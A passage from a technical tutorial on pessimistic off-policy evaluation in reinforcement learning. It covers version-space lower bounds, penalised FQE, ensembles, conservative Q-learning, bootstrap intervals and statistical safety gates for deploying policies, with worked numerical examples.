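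The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. A hundred times more data would reduce 0.01 to 0.0001 and raise the bound at p = 0.5 from 8.59 to 9.86. But the proven thresholds are large. Xie and colleagues use

ε = 139 V² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n + 39ε_F,

where V is the largest possible policy value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and candidate policies, and ε_F measures how far F is from containing the true Q-functions. With one policy, 1,000 functions, V = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε_F = 0, getting the threshold down to 0.01 takes about 12.8 million rows. Anyone with less data would probably choose a smaller threshold by judgement, in which case the estimate is still pessimistic but has no proven probability. The analyst also doesn't know ε_F, and Xie and colleagues leave the problem of choosing the threshold without it to future work.

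### Validity needs less than tightness

Bellman completeness did not appear in the proof. The lower bound is valid as long as F contains Q^π, however incomplete F is and however little of the target policy's behaviour the log covers. Completeness and coverage determine how close the bound is to the true value. Jiang and Xie show that, if F is complete, every function in the version space has a mean squared Bellman error of at most 2ε. Applying the usual conversion from the log to the target policy's visits then gives

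J(π) − J⁻(π) ≤ √(2Cε)/(1 − γ),

where C is the coverage coefficient.

Without completeness, a bad function can remain plausible because F contains no function that fits its targets better. Take the two-state process from earlier, where both states lead to state 2, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.95. Let F contain only (0, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and let the policy start in state 1. The function (−1, −2) has targets of −1.9 in both states. It fits them badly, with a mean squared error of 0.41, but the other two functions fit them even worse, so Ê is zero. All three functions remain plausible however much data we collect, so the bound stays at −1, which is valid but never gets closer to the policy's true value of 0.

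When F doesn't contain Q^π, the lower bound can exceed the policy's true value. In the earlier dosing example, the average reward is 0.4 at 4 mg and 0.6 at 6 mg, and a linear fit implies a value of 8 for always giving 8 mg. If F contains only linear functions, the data has equal numbers of each dose, and the threshold is 0.01, the lower bound is 4.84. But if 8 mg is toxic, the policy's true value is 2.

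Adding quadratic functions, limited to values between 0 and 10, makes the bound valid. A quadratic can match the log at 4 mg and 6 mg and take any value in that range at 8 mg, so the lower bound falls to 0. This bound is little help in choosing a dose, but the log doesn't support a higher one unless we assume a straight line. Enlarging the class is safer here than in FQE because new functions cannot remove Q^π from F, although they do increase |F|, which raises the threshold.

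### Why not subtract an error bar from the FQE estimate?

Jiang and Xie explain that subtracting FQE's error bound from its estimate, a simpler way to get a lower bound, generally fails because the error bound contains C, which depends on how often the target policy visits each state and action. In the one-state example, C is 1/p, which the analyst can read off the log, but in larger problems the visits depend on the unknown transitions. If the analyst guesses C = 2 when the true figure is 20, the error bound is too small by a factor of about 3.2.

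Minimising over the version space doesn't require C. Where the log has few rows, a function can be far too low without increasing Ê(f) much, so the minimum falls automatically. In the one-state table, the same threshold of 0.01 gave reductions of 1.41, 4.47 and 10 as go became rarer, exactly what the formula would have given with the correct C.

The error bar needs completeness to be valid as well as tight. With the three functions above, FQE started at (1, 2) stays there and gives an estimate of 1 for a policy whose true value is 0. More data shrinks the error bar, so the supposed lower bound rises towards 1. The version space still contains (0, 0), so minimising over it gives an estimate of at most 0.

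### Computing the minimum

Searching a version space directly is difficult because finding out whether a function belongs to it requires a regression. A more convenient form replaces the threshold with a penalty:

minimise J_f(π) + λÊ(f) over f in F.

A larger λ penalises inconsistency with the log more heavily and makes the estimate less pessimistic. If we ignore the limits on the values in the one-state example, the minimising function has f(go) = 10 − 50/(λp). Setting λ = 70.7 reproduces the earlier bound of 8.59 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 the same λ gives −4.14, whereas the threshold gave 5.53. The estimate therefore falls faster with a fixed penalty than with a fixed threshold as the data become thinner, and a λ tuned on one policy may make the estimate for another far too pessimistic.

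Any λ still gives a valid lower bound. Q^π is one of the candidates and Ê(Q^π) ≤ ε with high probability, so the minimum of J_f(π) + λÊ(f) over the candidates, minus λε, is at most J(π). In this example, the λ with the highest bound gives the same answer as the threshold.

The penalised form has weaker guarantees for learning a policy. Xie and colleagues' bound on its error falls as n^(−1/5) in general and as n^(−1/3) for linear classes, compared with n^(−1/2) for the threshold version. Halving these bounds takes 32, 8 and 4 times as much data respectively.

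When F consists of linear functions φ(s, a)ᵀw, the inner minimum has an exact formula:

Ê(w) = (Aw − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Aw − b).

Here A and Σ are the matrices from the LSTDQ coverage coefficient of Amortila and colleagues, calculated from the log, and b is the average of φ(s, a)r. Ê is a convex quadratic function of w and J_f(π) is linear in w, so standard software can solve the penalised problem quickly. Limiting the size of the weights only adds convex constraints.

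If A is invertible and there are no such limits, we can even write down the answer to the threshold version:

J⁻(π) = ν₀ᵀA⁻¹b − √ε × √(ν₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀν₀),

where ν₀ is the average feature vector at the start. The term ν₀ᵀA⁻¹b is the LSTDQ estimate. The second square root, multiplied by 1 − γ and squared, is the coverage coefficient itself. For linear classes, then, the pessimistic estimate is an error bar after all, but one that supplies its own coverage. If A is close to zero, as in the two-state class (w, 2w) at γ = 5/6, Ê hardly rules out anything and the bound can fall without limit.

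Neural networks have no such formula. We have to train one network to find the lowest policy value while training a second to predict the targets computed from the first. Jiang and Xie report some successes with minimax problems like this, but say they can be hard to tune and behave very differently from repeated regression, with which deep reinforcement learning researchers have years of practical experience. People usually use approximations based on repeated regression instead.

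Errors in the two searches also have opposite effects. If the second network fits badly, Ê(f) is too small, so more functions count as plausible and the estimate is too low, which is safe for a lower bound. If the first network stops before reaching the minimum, the reported value is too high and may not be a lower bound.

A model-based version does not need the competing predictor. The analyst keeps every environment model whose log-loss, the usual measure of fit for predicted probabilities, is close to the best, and reports the lowest policy value among them. The analyst can also compare a new policy with the current one in the same model, so that uncertainty affecting both equally cancels. However, finding the worst plausible model is a hard optimisation problem.

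### Penalties at every state and action

The version space is pessimistic about one number, the average value at the start. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, are instead pessimistic about every state and action. Their algorithm learns a policy, but replacing its maximum over actions with the target policy's actions turns it into a pessimistic form of FQE:

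1. Compute the regression targets from the previous round's lowered predictions, and fit them as usual.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) from the fitted function. The penalty must be at least as large as the regression's error at every state and action, with high probability.
3. Clip the result to the range of possible values, and repeat.

If the previous round's predictions are too low everywhere, the new targets are also too low on average. Subtracting the penalty then ensures that the new predictions are too low, so by induction the final estimate is a lower bound on the policy's value.

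For linear functions, the penalty is β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ(s, a)), where Σ̂ is the matrix from linear FQE. The penalty is large when the features of a state and action point in a direction that is rare in the log. The multiplier β is proportional to the number of features and the horizon, but the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so practitioners have to choose β themselves.

The penalties compound because each round lowers the next round's targets. If J_K(π) is the value over K steps, the estimate can fall short of it by up to

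2 Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} γ^t E_t[Γ(s_t, a_t)],

where E_t averages over the target policy's states and actions at step t. The factor of 2 covers the case where a regression is already too low by Γ before we subtract another Γ. A constant penalty of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 eventually lowers the estimate by 10.

In the one-state example, this approach gives the same bounds as the version space if Γ(go) = √(0.01/p). The two differ when the target policy takes several actions. Suppose the log again contains 4 mg and 6 mg doses, but rewards really are linear, and the target is the earlier policy that gives 2 mg or 8 mg with equal probability. Its average reward is 0.5, so its value is 5. With a threshold of 0.01 and linear functions, the version space gives a lower bound of 4. A matching penalty is the largest error that the threshold permits at each dose separately, which is 0.316 at both 2 mg and 8 mg. These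 penalties add up to 3.16 over time and lower the estimate to 1.84. The penalty gives a lower estimate because no single line within the threshold is 0.316 too low at both doses; a line that is much too low at 8 mg is too high at 2 mg.

The same happens along a path. Suppose a process passes through 20 states and earns 1 in each, without discounting, so the policy is worth 20. Each state makes up 5% of the log, and F is a table. A function with a mean squared Bellman error of 0.01 can be too low by √(0.01/0.05) = 0.447 in one state, but only if it is exact in the others. If the error is spread evenly, it can be 0.1 in every state. Minimising over the version space therefore gives 18, whereas a penalty of 0.447 in every state gives 11.06. Someone who knew that F was a table could design smaller penalties, but the general linear formula subtracts the worst-case error in every state.

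Xie and colleagues obtain a corresponding improvement in their theory. For linear problems with few actions, their error bound grows with √d, where d is the number of features, while the bound of Jin and colleagues grows with d. At d = 100, the √d bound gives the same guarantee with about a hundredth of the data, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues note that splitting the sample can improve their factor of d.

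Subtracting a penalty at every state and action also requires a stronger assumption about the function class F. The fit minus its penalty may lie outside F, so Bellman completeness no longer guarantees that F can represent the next round's target function. Theorists usually assume that the Bellman operator maps every function, inside F or not, into F. Jiang and Xie show that, in the policy-learning version, linear classes satisfy this assumption only if the environment is a linear Markov decision process. The advantage of penalties is easier computation, since each round needs only an ordinary regression and a measure of its uncertainty.

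### Testing candidates with weight functions

One can also define plausible functions without squaring their errors. One multiplies each one-step error by a weight function w(s, a), averages the products over the log, and keeps the candidates whose average is close to zero for every w in a chosen set W. The lowest and highest policy values among these candidates form an interval. Nan Jiang and Jiawei Huang, and separately Yihao Feng and colleagues, developed intervals of this kind in 2020.

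Each of these averages, divided by 1 − γ, is the amount by which the doubly robust correction would change the candidate's policy value if w were the true ratio of the target policy's visit frequencies to those in the log. The method therefore keeps the candidates whose policy values would change little under this correction, whichever weight function in W is used.

Jiang and Xie explain that the interval is valid if F contains Q^π, because the one-step errors of Q^π average to zero under any weighting. It is also tight if W contains the true ratio, and Bellman completeness isn't needed. In the one-state example with equal numbers of go and stop rows, the true weights are 2 for go and 0 for stop, so the weighted average error is 0.1(f(go) − 10), which is zero only if f(go) = 10. If W contains only equal weights, errors at go and stop can cancel. The function with values of 0 for go and 1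 for stop then has zero average error, as does the true Q-function with values of 10 and 9, so the interval runs from 0 to 10, which is valid but uninformative.

W doesn't always need to contain the true ratio. When the Bellman errors are linear in some features, it is enough for the weighted log to have the same average features as the target policy's visits. In the example with doses of 2 mg and 8 mg, the true ratio doesn't exist because neither dose is in the log. But both the log and the target policy average 5 mg, so a weight of 1 on every row is enough.

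Zanette and Wainwright, in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Feng and colleagues proved their intervals valid but did not bound their width, and that Jiang and Huang analysed the case of unlimited data. Their own method uses test functions h, which need not be density ratios, and keeps a candidate if

|average of h × one-step error| ≤ √(ρ/n) × √(average of h² + ρ/n)

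for every h. The number ρ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and test functions. Dividing by the size of h on the log puts all the tests on the same scale, and the added ρ/n prevents a test function that is almost zero on the logged rows from having much influence.

Adding a test function can rule out more candidates, but it also raises ρ, which loosens all the tests. If an analyst combines several families of test functions, then apart from this increase in ρ, the width of the interval depends on the family that suits the problem best. For example, including both candidate density ratios and candidate Bellman errors protects against one family being wrong.

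For linear functions of d features, Zanette and Wainwright use d test functions, one for each principal direction of the logged features. Each adds two linear constraints, so finding the ends of the interval is a quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time even without Bellman completeness. The squared measure Ê is closely related. For a linear class, take the squared average that each linear test function produces and divide it by that function's mean square on the log; Ê is the largest of these ratios.

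Zanette and Wainwright also weaken the requirement that F contain Q^π. F need only contain a function that passes every test with unlimited data and implies the right policy value. If F contains only constants, for example, the constant 10 passes the test with weights of 2 and 0 and gives the right value for the policy that always goes. With equal weights, only the constant 5 passes, and the interval shrinks towards 5 as the log grows. The interval's validity can therefore depend on the test functions, which the analyst has to choose without knowing Q^π.

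## How is pessimism added to deep networks, and does it work?

Minimising over a version space is hard with neural networks, so practitioners usually keep FQE's repeated regressions and make the estimate pessimistic by changing the regression targets, the loss or the final reported value. Most of these changes come from research on learning policies, where overestimates are more harmful because training shifts the policy towards overestimated actions. When the target policy is fixed, we only need to know whether the estimate is below the policy's true value, and by how much.

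### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of Q-networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights or different samples of the log. To evaluate a policy with an ensemble, the analyst runs FQE N times and calculates a policy value from each network. The pessimistic estimate is

J⁻(π) = mean(Ĵ₁, …, Ĵ_N) − k × SD(Ĵ₁, …, Ĵ_N),

where SD is the standard deviation and k sets the degree of pessimism. A simpler version reports the lowest of the N values. If four networks give 12, 10, 9 and 9, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the estimate is 7.55 with k = 2, and the minimum is 9.

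The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, but the formula with k does not. If the values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 4 is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below.

Policy-learning methods usually subtract the standard deviation at every state and action, because the policy has to compare actions. This can be needlessly pessimistic when estimating a policy's value. Suppose two initial states are equally common, and one network estimates their values as 8 and 12 while another estimates 12 and 8. Both networks give a policy value of 10, so the standard deviation of the policy value is 0, but the standard deviation at each state is 2. With k = 1, the pessimistic estimate is 10 if we average over the states before subtracting the standard deviation, and 8 if we subtract it at each state first.

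Setting k = 1.645 would give a 95% lower confidence bound if the spread of the networks matched the true standard error and the errors were normal. But networks that differ only in their starting weights are all trained on the same noisy rewards. In the noisy one-state example, the action go gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy that always goes is worth 10. If the logged go rewards average 1.05, every network that fits them well gives 10.5. The standard deviation across networks is then zero, so no value of k brings the estimate below 10. Refitting on resampled episodes, as Hao and colleagues do, would make the spread reflect the noise in the rewards.

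*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives a formula for the standard deviation when the networks are extremely wide and differ only in their starting weights. The standard deviation then depends only on how much the starting weights still affect the predictions for the target policy's actions after training, which can indicate how far those actions are from the data. The rewards do not appear in the formula, so making them noisier would not change the standard deviation.

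### Separate or shared targets

When several networks run together, the analyst has to decide which predictions go into the targets. With independent targets, network i uses only its own previous predictions, as in ordinary FQE:

y_i = r + γQ_i(s′, π).

With shared targets, every network fits the same lowered number:

y = r + γ[mean_j Q_j(s′, π) − k × SD_j Q_j(s′, π)].

Policy-learning methods often train all their networks on one shared pessimistic target. In 2018, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues used the lower of two networks' predictions as this target to counter overestimation, and many methods for logged data extended the idea to larger ensembles. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that sharing the target can make the estimates optimistic, even though it applies pessimism in every round.

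The dosing example shows why. The log contains 4 mg and 6 mg doses, the target policy gives 8 mg, and F contains straight lines, so the prediction at 8 mg is twice the fitted value at 6 mg minus the fitted value at 4 mg. Suppose the discounted standard deviation across the networks is 3 for what follows a 4 mg dose and 1 for what follows a 6 mg dose. With k = 1, the shared targets are 3 lower at 4 mg and 1 lower at 6 mg. Lowering the targets this way makes the line steeper and raises the estimate at 8 mg, which changes by 2 × (−1) − (−3) = +1.

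With independent targets, each network produces its own line, and the analyst calculates the spread at 8 mg afterwards. If the disagreements at the two doses are unrelated, the standard deviation at 8 mg is √(2² × 1² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, and the analyst subtracts this.

The general result for very wide networks has the same form. Let C be a matrix that gives the effect of each row's target on the prediction for each row's next state and target-policy action, and let M = I + γC + γ²C² + … add up these effects over the rounds. If u_i is the contribution of network i's starting weights in a single round, the amounts subtracted with k = 1 are

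- independent targets: SD(Mu_i);
- shared targets: M × SD(u_i).

A standard deviation can't be negative, but M can have negative entries, such as the weight of −1 on the 4 mg dose. With shared targets, the penalty can therefore be negative and raise the estimate.

To see how easily this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear functions, 25 logged transitions each and γ = 0.5. After they excluded problems where the rounds would diverge, 221 had a negative penalty for at least one next state. A problem counted even if only one of its 25 predictions was raised, so the figure does not measure how often the whole policy value would be too high.

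They conclude that independent targets always give pessimistic values. These values are pessimistic relative to the ensemble's mean, but that mean may be far above the true value. In the earlier example, the policy is worth 2 if 8 mg is toxic, but every straight line through the data gives 8. The networks therefore all give 8, so their standard deviation is zero and subtracting any multiple of it still leaves 8.

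More flexible networks may disagree at 8 mg, but the log doesn't guarantee that their disagreement will be as large as their error. The networks usually share an architecture and training procedure, so they may extrapolate in the same way. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that architectures can be biased and that ensembles can't predict accurately when the log contains no data on suboptimal actions. For such logs, they add a second form of pessimism by directly lowering the values of the policy's actions.

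### Conservative Q-learning

That second form comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They designed conservative Q-learning (CQL) for learning policies, but note that its evaluation step can also be used alone. In each round, the network minimises

½E_D[(f(s, a) − y)²] + α(E_D[f(s, π)] − E_D[f(s, a)]).

The first part is FQE's squared error. The second part, weighted by α, lowers the predictions for the actions the target policy would take in the logged states and raises them for the actions in the log.

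If F is a table, we can solve for the minimum exactly. Each round first computes the average target, as in FQE, and then subtracts

α(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1),

where π_b(a|s) is the share of each action among the logged rows for that state. Actions that the target policy takes more often than the behaviour policy lose value, and other actions gain it. On the coin-flipping log, the policy that always goes has a ratio of 2 for go and 0 for stop. With α = 0.1, each round lowers go by 0.1 and raises stop by 0.1, so the values converge to 9 and 8.2 instead of 10 and 9.

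The estimated value of stop could therefore be too high for some policies, but CQL only aims to lower the average over the target policy's own actions. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a version without the term that raises the values of logged actions. This version can give a lower bound for every state and action, but its estimate of the policy value is lower.

The average reduction in a state, before it accumulates over later steps, is α times

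D(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1].

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when the two policies match.

For the result to be a lower bound, the reduction has to outweigh the sampling error. With a table, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value is below the true value in every logged state, with probability at least 1 − δ, if in each of those states

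α × D(s) > cR/[(1 − γ)√n(s)].

Here R is the largest reward, n(s) is the number of rows for the state, and c depends on the noise and on δ. With unlimited data, any positive α is enough.

The condition is hard to use with a neural network because the analyst doesn't know c and, in a continuous state space, the same state rarely appears twice. Kumar and colleagues fixed α at constant values for Atari games and adjusted it automatically during training for continuous control tasks. Neither choice comes with a proof of how likely the estimate is to be below the true value.

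A fixed α can be far too large for one policy and too small for another. In the noisy one-state example, a log of 1,000 rows gives an FQE estimate with a standard error of 10/√n_go, where n_go is the number of go rows. Here are the reductions for the policy that always goes, using a normal approximation for the third column:

| Share of go rows | CQL reduction at α = 0.1 | Reduction needed for a 95% lower bound | Smallest sufficient α |
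|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.64 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.52 | None |

CQL's penalty depends on how much the policies differ, whereas the sampling error depends on the number of relevant rows. In the last row of the table, the policies are identical, so CQL subtracts nothing, although the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More data doesn't change the second column. With 100,000 rows, half of them with the action "go", the needed reduction falls to 0.07, but CQL at α = 0.1 still subtracts 1.

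If the log contains none of the target policy's actions in some state, the method has no solution when values are stored in a table, because it can lower the missing action's value without limit and never increase the squared error. A network avoids this only because changing one prediction also changes others, so the size of the reduction depends on the architecture and training time.

The penalty can also have no effect when the function class ties predictions together. If F contains only constant functions, every action gets the same prediction, so lowering predictions for the target policy's actions and raising them for the logged actions cancel out. CQL then gives 5 on the original coin-flipping log for every policy and every α, including the policy that always stops, which is worth 0. Kumar and colleagues extend their theorem to linear functions and very wide networks, again for a suitable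 α, but no α is suitable for constant functions.

In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) add a similar term for unfamiliar states. It lowers values in states where an ensemble of environment models disagrees and raises them in the logged states. They prove a lower bound when rewards and transitions are known exactly and the new term is small enough relative to CQL's. They note that with real data, nobody can bound the error outside the log.

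The extra term's main purpose was to guide a learned policy back to familiar states. FQE evaluates its network only at logged next states and initial states, so for a fixed policy, a penalty on other states affects the estimate only indirectly, through the network's shared weights. The term may even raise the estimate, because part of it raises values in the logged states.

### Training a network to find the lowest plausible value

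The penalised version-space method, which Xie and colleagues developed for policy learning, can also be written as a loss for two neural networks, f and g. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold f fixed and train g to minimise L(g; f), the mean squared error in predicting r + γf(s′, π).
2. Hold g fixed and train f to minimise J_f(π) + λ[L(f; f) − L(g; f)].

The first term in step 2 lowers the estimated policy value, and the bracketed terms, which estimate the mean squared Bellman error of f, limit how far it falls.

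Unlike in FQE, f also changes its own targets during step 2. For a single row, with y = r + γf(s′, π), the gradient of the terms in brackets is

2(f(s, a) − y)∇f(s, a) − 2γ(f(s, a) − g(s, a))∇f(s′, π),

where ∇ gives the change in a prediction as the weights of f change. The first part is FQE's usual gradient. The second part adjusts the value of the next state, using f − g as an estimate of the Bellman error in place of the noisy one-step error. If g predicts the average target accurately, this avoids the double-sampling problem.

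Dropping the second part would remove the need for g and leave FQE with an extra term that lowers the initial values, but this shortcut would make the estimate less pessimistic. In the one-state example with λ = 70.7 and equal numbers of go and stop rows, the full method gives 8.59, whereas the shortcut gives 9.86. The shortcut's reduction is only a tenth as large because it leaves out the effect that lowering f(go) has on its own target. At γ = 0.99, the reduction would be a hundredth as large.

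The guarantee requires training to reach the minimum, and even without the shortcut, the analyst can't tell from the log whether it has. Jiang and Xie also point out that holding λ fixed gives a method with its own statistical behaviour, so it needs a separate analysis even if the search succeeds.

### Do the estimates fall below the true value?

One can test a 95% lower bound by computing it on many simulated logs and checking that it exceeds the policy's true value on no more than about 5% of them.

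*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) tests bootstrapped two-sided intervals in this way. The first experiment used Frozen Lake, a grid problem small enough for FQE to use a table. The behaviour policy was the near-optimal target policy with some random actions added. Across 200 logs, the intervals contained the true value almost as often as they should when the logs were large, but much less often when the logs had fewer than 50 episodes.

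To widen the intervals, they added two copies of every row, one with the reward raised by a quarter of the standard deviation of the logged rewards and one with it lowered by the same amount. This raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it also adds variation in states where the reward never changes and resampling alone produces none. On small logs, the widened intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, or slightly more often.

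They also tested FQE with neural networks on three simulated robots, Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The target policy was near-optimal, and the behaviour policy was a noisier version of it. Each network trained for a million gradient steps. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but with ten episodes they varied widely and often missed it, especially for Reacher. Adding more noise to the rewards helped, but sometimes made the intervals wider.

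Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, made a bigger difference. Without it, some FQE intervals were so far off that they lay outside the plotted range. Kostrikov and Nachum note that the stronger regularisation in a model-based version could bias the intervals enough to miss the true value, as on HalfCheetah.

Their theory explains this trade-off. Regularisation pulls the estimates for rare actions towards a default, which makes them less sensitive to a few rows, but the bootstrap interval then surrounds the regularised value. Suppose go makes up 1% of the rows in the one-state example, and the regularisation gives a default reward of 0 the same weight as those rows. The estimated reward for go is then 0.5, and the estimated policy value is 5 when the true value is 10. This estimate is pessimistic, but if go had a reward of −1, the same regularisation would overestimate the policy's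 value as −5 when the true value is −10.

The robot results come from only five random seeds, so they can't establish that the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. A method whose intervals contained it only 80% of the time would still succeed on all five seeds about a third of the time. The target and logging policies were also similar, so the tests did not measure how the intervals perform when they differ greatly.

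The evidence on ensembles is less encouraging. Kostrikov and Nachum report that in early experiments, ensembles trained on the whole log, without resampling, gave poor confidence intervals. This fits the theory for wide networks, where the spread of an ensemble's estimates doesn't depend on the noise in the rewards.

Kumar and colleagues compared the returns predicted by CQL and several alternatives with the actual discounted returns of the learned policies. CQL underestimated the returns on all three tasks, as intended, and removing the term that raises the values of logged actions lowered the estimates further. The alternatives, which included taking the minimum over ensembles of different sizes, tended to overestimate.

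An estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low would be too low on all three tasks one time in eight. Showing with 95% confidence that a bound fails at most 5% of the time would take at least 59 independent tests without a failure. Training had also steered the policies in the comparison towards actions with high predicted values, so the comparison may exaggerate how much an ensemble would overestimate the value of a policy chosen without using its predictions. Kumar and colleagues averaged the predictions over all logged states, whereas a policy's value is an average over the initial states.

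### Good policies don't prove that a bound is valid

Much of the evidence for deep pessimistic methods comes from the scores of the policies they produce. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, using data from other journeys. With independent targets, policies trained using 64 networks had normalised scores of 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes, compared with 46.8 and 58.2 using four networks. Policies trained with shared pessimistic targets failed completely on these maze tasks with either number of networks.

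The successful runs subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations. The researchers chose these multiples by comparing the scores of the resulting policies. If the errors were normal and the standard deviation accurate, a bound 4 standard deviations below the estimate would exceed the true value only about once in 30,000 cases. Such large multiples suggest that the standard deviation understated the error or that the extra pessimism helped training in some other way, but the scores don't show which.

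Training with 64 separate networks was also slow, running at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles that needed less computation, such as one network with 64 outputs, trained nearly as fast as a single network but were unreliable on the mazes.

*GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble in a similar way. It generates many possible actions in each state and scores each one by the ensemble's mean minus λ standard deviations, plus a bonus for actions common in the log. Wang and colleagues tune λ and the other settings after training by trying different values. The main results are again normalised policy scores, which don't show whether the lower bounds were below the true values.

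Estimates that are all too high can still rank policies correctly and so lead to good choices. An estimate of 0 for every policy is a valid lower bound if rewards are never negative, but it doesn't help choose between policies.

### The reduction has to vary with the data

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, point out that subtracting the same constant from every estimate does not improve the choice of policy. They illustrate why pessimism matters with a choice among 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others with probability 0.01. The log contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

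At least one of the poor actions will almost certainly have a reward of 1 on its only trial, so its average is 1, slightly above the first action's average of about 0.99. Choosing the highest average therefore nearly always picks a poor action. Subtracting 0.5 from every average leaves the poor action ahead, 0.5 to 0.49. Subtracting more from actions with fewer trials corrects the choice. The penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, with a 5% chance of error shared among all 1,000 actions, is about 0.02 for the first action and 2.2 for each of the others, which puts the first action clearly ahead.

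Buckman and colleagues also derive a general bound on the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate. It is the sum of two terms:

- the lowest total, over all policies, of a policy's shortfall from the best policy and the amount by which its value is underestimated;
- the largest overestimate of any policy.

Subtracting a constant from every estimate raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so the bound stays the same. To improve the bound, a reduction must lower the second term by more than it raises the first. It therefore has to be large for policies whose estimates may be far too high, and small for at least one good policy.

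The amount by which CQL lowers its value estimates varies, but Buckman and colleagues class it with methods that penalise distance from the behaviour policy, however informative the data are. Penalties based on statistical uncertainty instead shrink as evidence accumulates. In an 8 × 8 grid problem, methods using uncertainty approached the best possible policy as the log grew, but a method that penalised distance did not.

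In 2020 they had no equivalent uncertainty measure for neural networks. They considered the only available one a trivial upper bound, and said that ensembles lacked a good theoretical basis. The later analysis of very wide networks explains what affects how much an ensemble's predictions vary, but doesn't connect that variation to the true error.

In their neural-network experiments on four small video games, they therefore penalised distance. On Freeway, one of the four, the resulting policy barely improved on imitating the log. With some mixtures of good and random play in the log, the same algorithm without a penalty was nearly optimal.

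## When can a pessimistic estimate decide whether a policy is deployed?

A pessimistic estimate can serve as a safety gate, a rule that lets a new policy into use only if its estimate clears a threshold. The rule works as a statistical test:

1. Set the threshold before computing any estimates. It can be a fixed requirement or the current policy's value.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value, for example at 95%.
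3. Deploy the new policy if the bound exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

If the quantity is something to be kept low, such as collisions per trip, the analyst needs an upper confidence bound and deploys the policy only if that bound is below the limit. A lower bound on collisions would fall as the data became thinner, so using it would favour the policies with the least data.

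In the one-state example, the current policy flips a coin between go and stop and is worth 5. The new policy always goes and is worth 10. With noisy rewards and 1,000 logged rows, the FQE estimate has a standard error of 0.45. If the estimate is 10, the 95% lower bound is 9.26, which is above 5, so the new policy passes. On the noiseless version, conservative Q-learning gives 9 with α = 0.1, which also passes, but 4 with α = 0.6, which fails. Neither α corresponds to a known error rate, so the gate has a known error rate only if the pessimistic estimate is a valid confidence bound.

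Here is how often policies of different true values would pass with a threshold of 5, if the estimate is right on average and its standard error is 0.45:

| True value | Estimate exceeds 5 | 95% lower bound exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 5.5 | 87% | 30% |
| 6 | 99% | 72% |

Using the lower bound limits the chance of passing an unacceptable policy to 5%, but most policies that are only slightly better than the current one also fail.

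The 5% limits the chance that an unacceptable policy passes, not the share of deployed policies that are unacceptable. Suppose a company tests 100 policies, of which 90 are just below the threshold and 10 are worth 5.5. About 4.5 of the 90 and 3 of the 10 pass, so about 60% of the deployed policies are below the threshold.

These rates also depend on the function class being adequate. With constant functions, the 90% interval for every policy runs from about 4.55 to 5.45. If the threshold is 4, the policy that always stops passes, even though its true value is 0.

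### Bounding the difference between two policies

When the threshold is the current policy's value, the analyst usually has to estimate that value too. The analyst could require the new policy's lower bound to exceed the current policy's upper bound. But if both estimates come from the same log, their errors may partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so a lower bound on the difference can give a less conservative test.

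Suppose the new policy chooses go 55% of the time, so that it is worth 5.5. With a table, FQE estimates its value as 5.5 times the average reward in the go rows, and the coin-flipping policy's value as 5 times the same average. An unusually high average therefore raises both estimates. If the average comes out at its true value of 1, the results are:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | One-sided 95% bound |
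|---|---|---|---|
| New policy's value | 5.5 | 0.246 | At least 5.10 |
| Current policy's value | 5 | 0.224 | At most 5.37 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.022 | At least 0.46 |

The new policy fails if we compare the separate bounds, because 5.10 is less than 5.37, but it passes if we bound the difference, which is clearly positive.

The gain is smaller when the policies depend on different rows, but it remains. If two estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 1, separate 95% bounds require a gap of 3.29 between them, whereas a 95% bound on the difference requires 2.33.

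### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm around such a test. The user chooses a threshold and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". Earlier that year, the same researchers had proposed a lower bound on a policy's value, computed from logged data, in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*.

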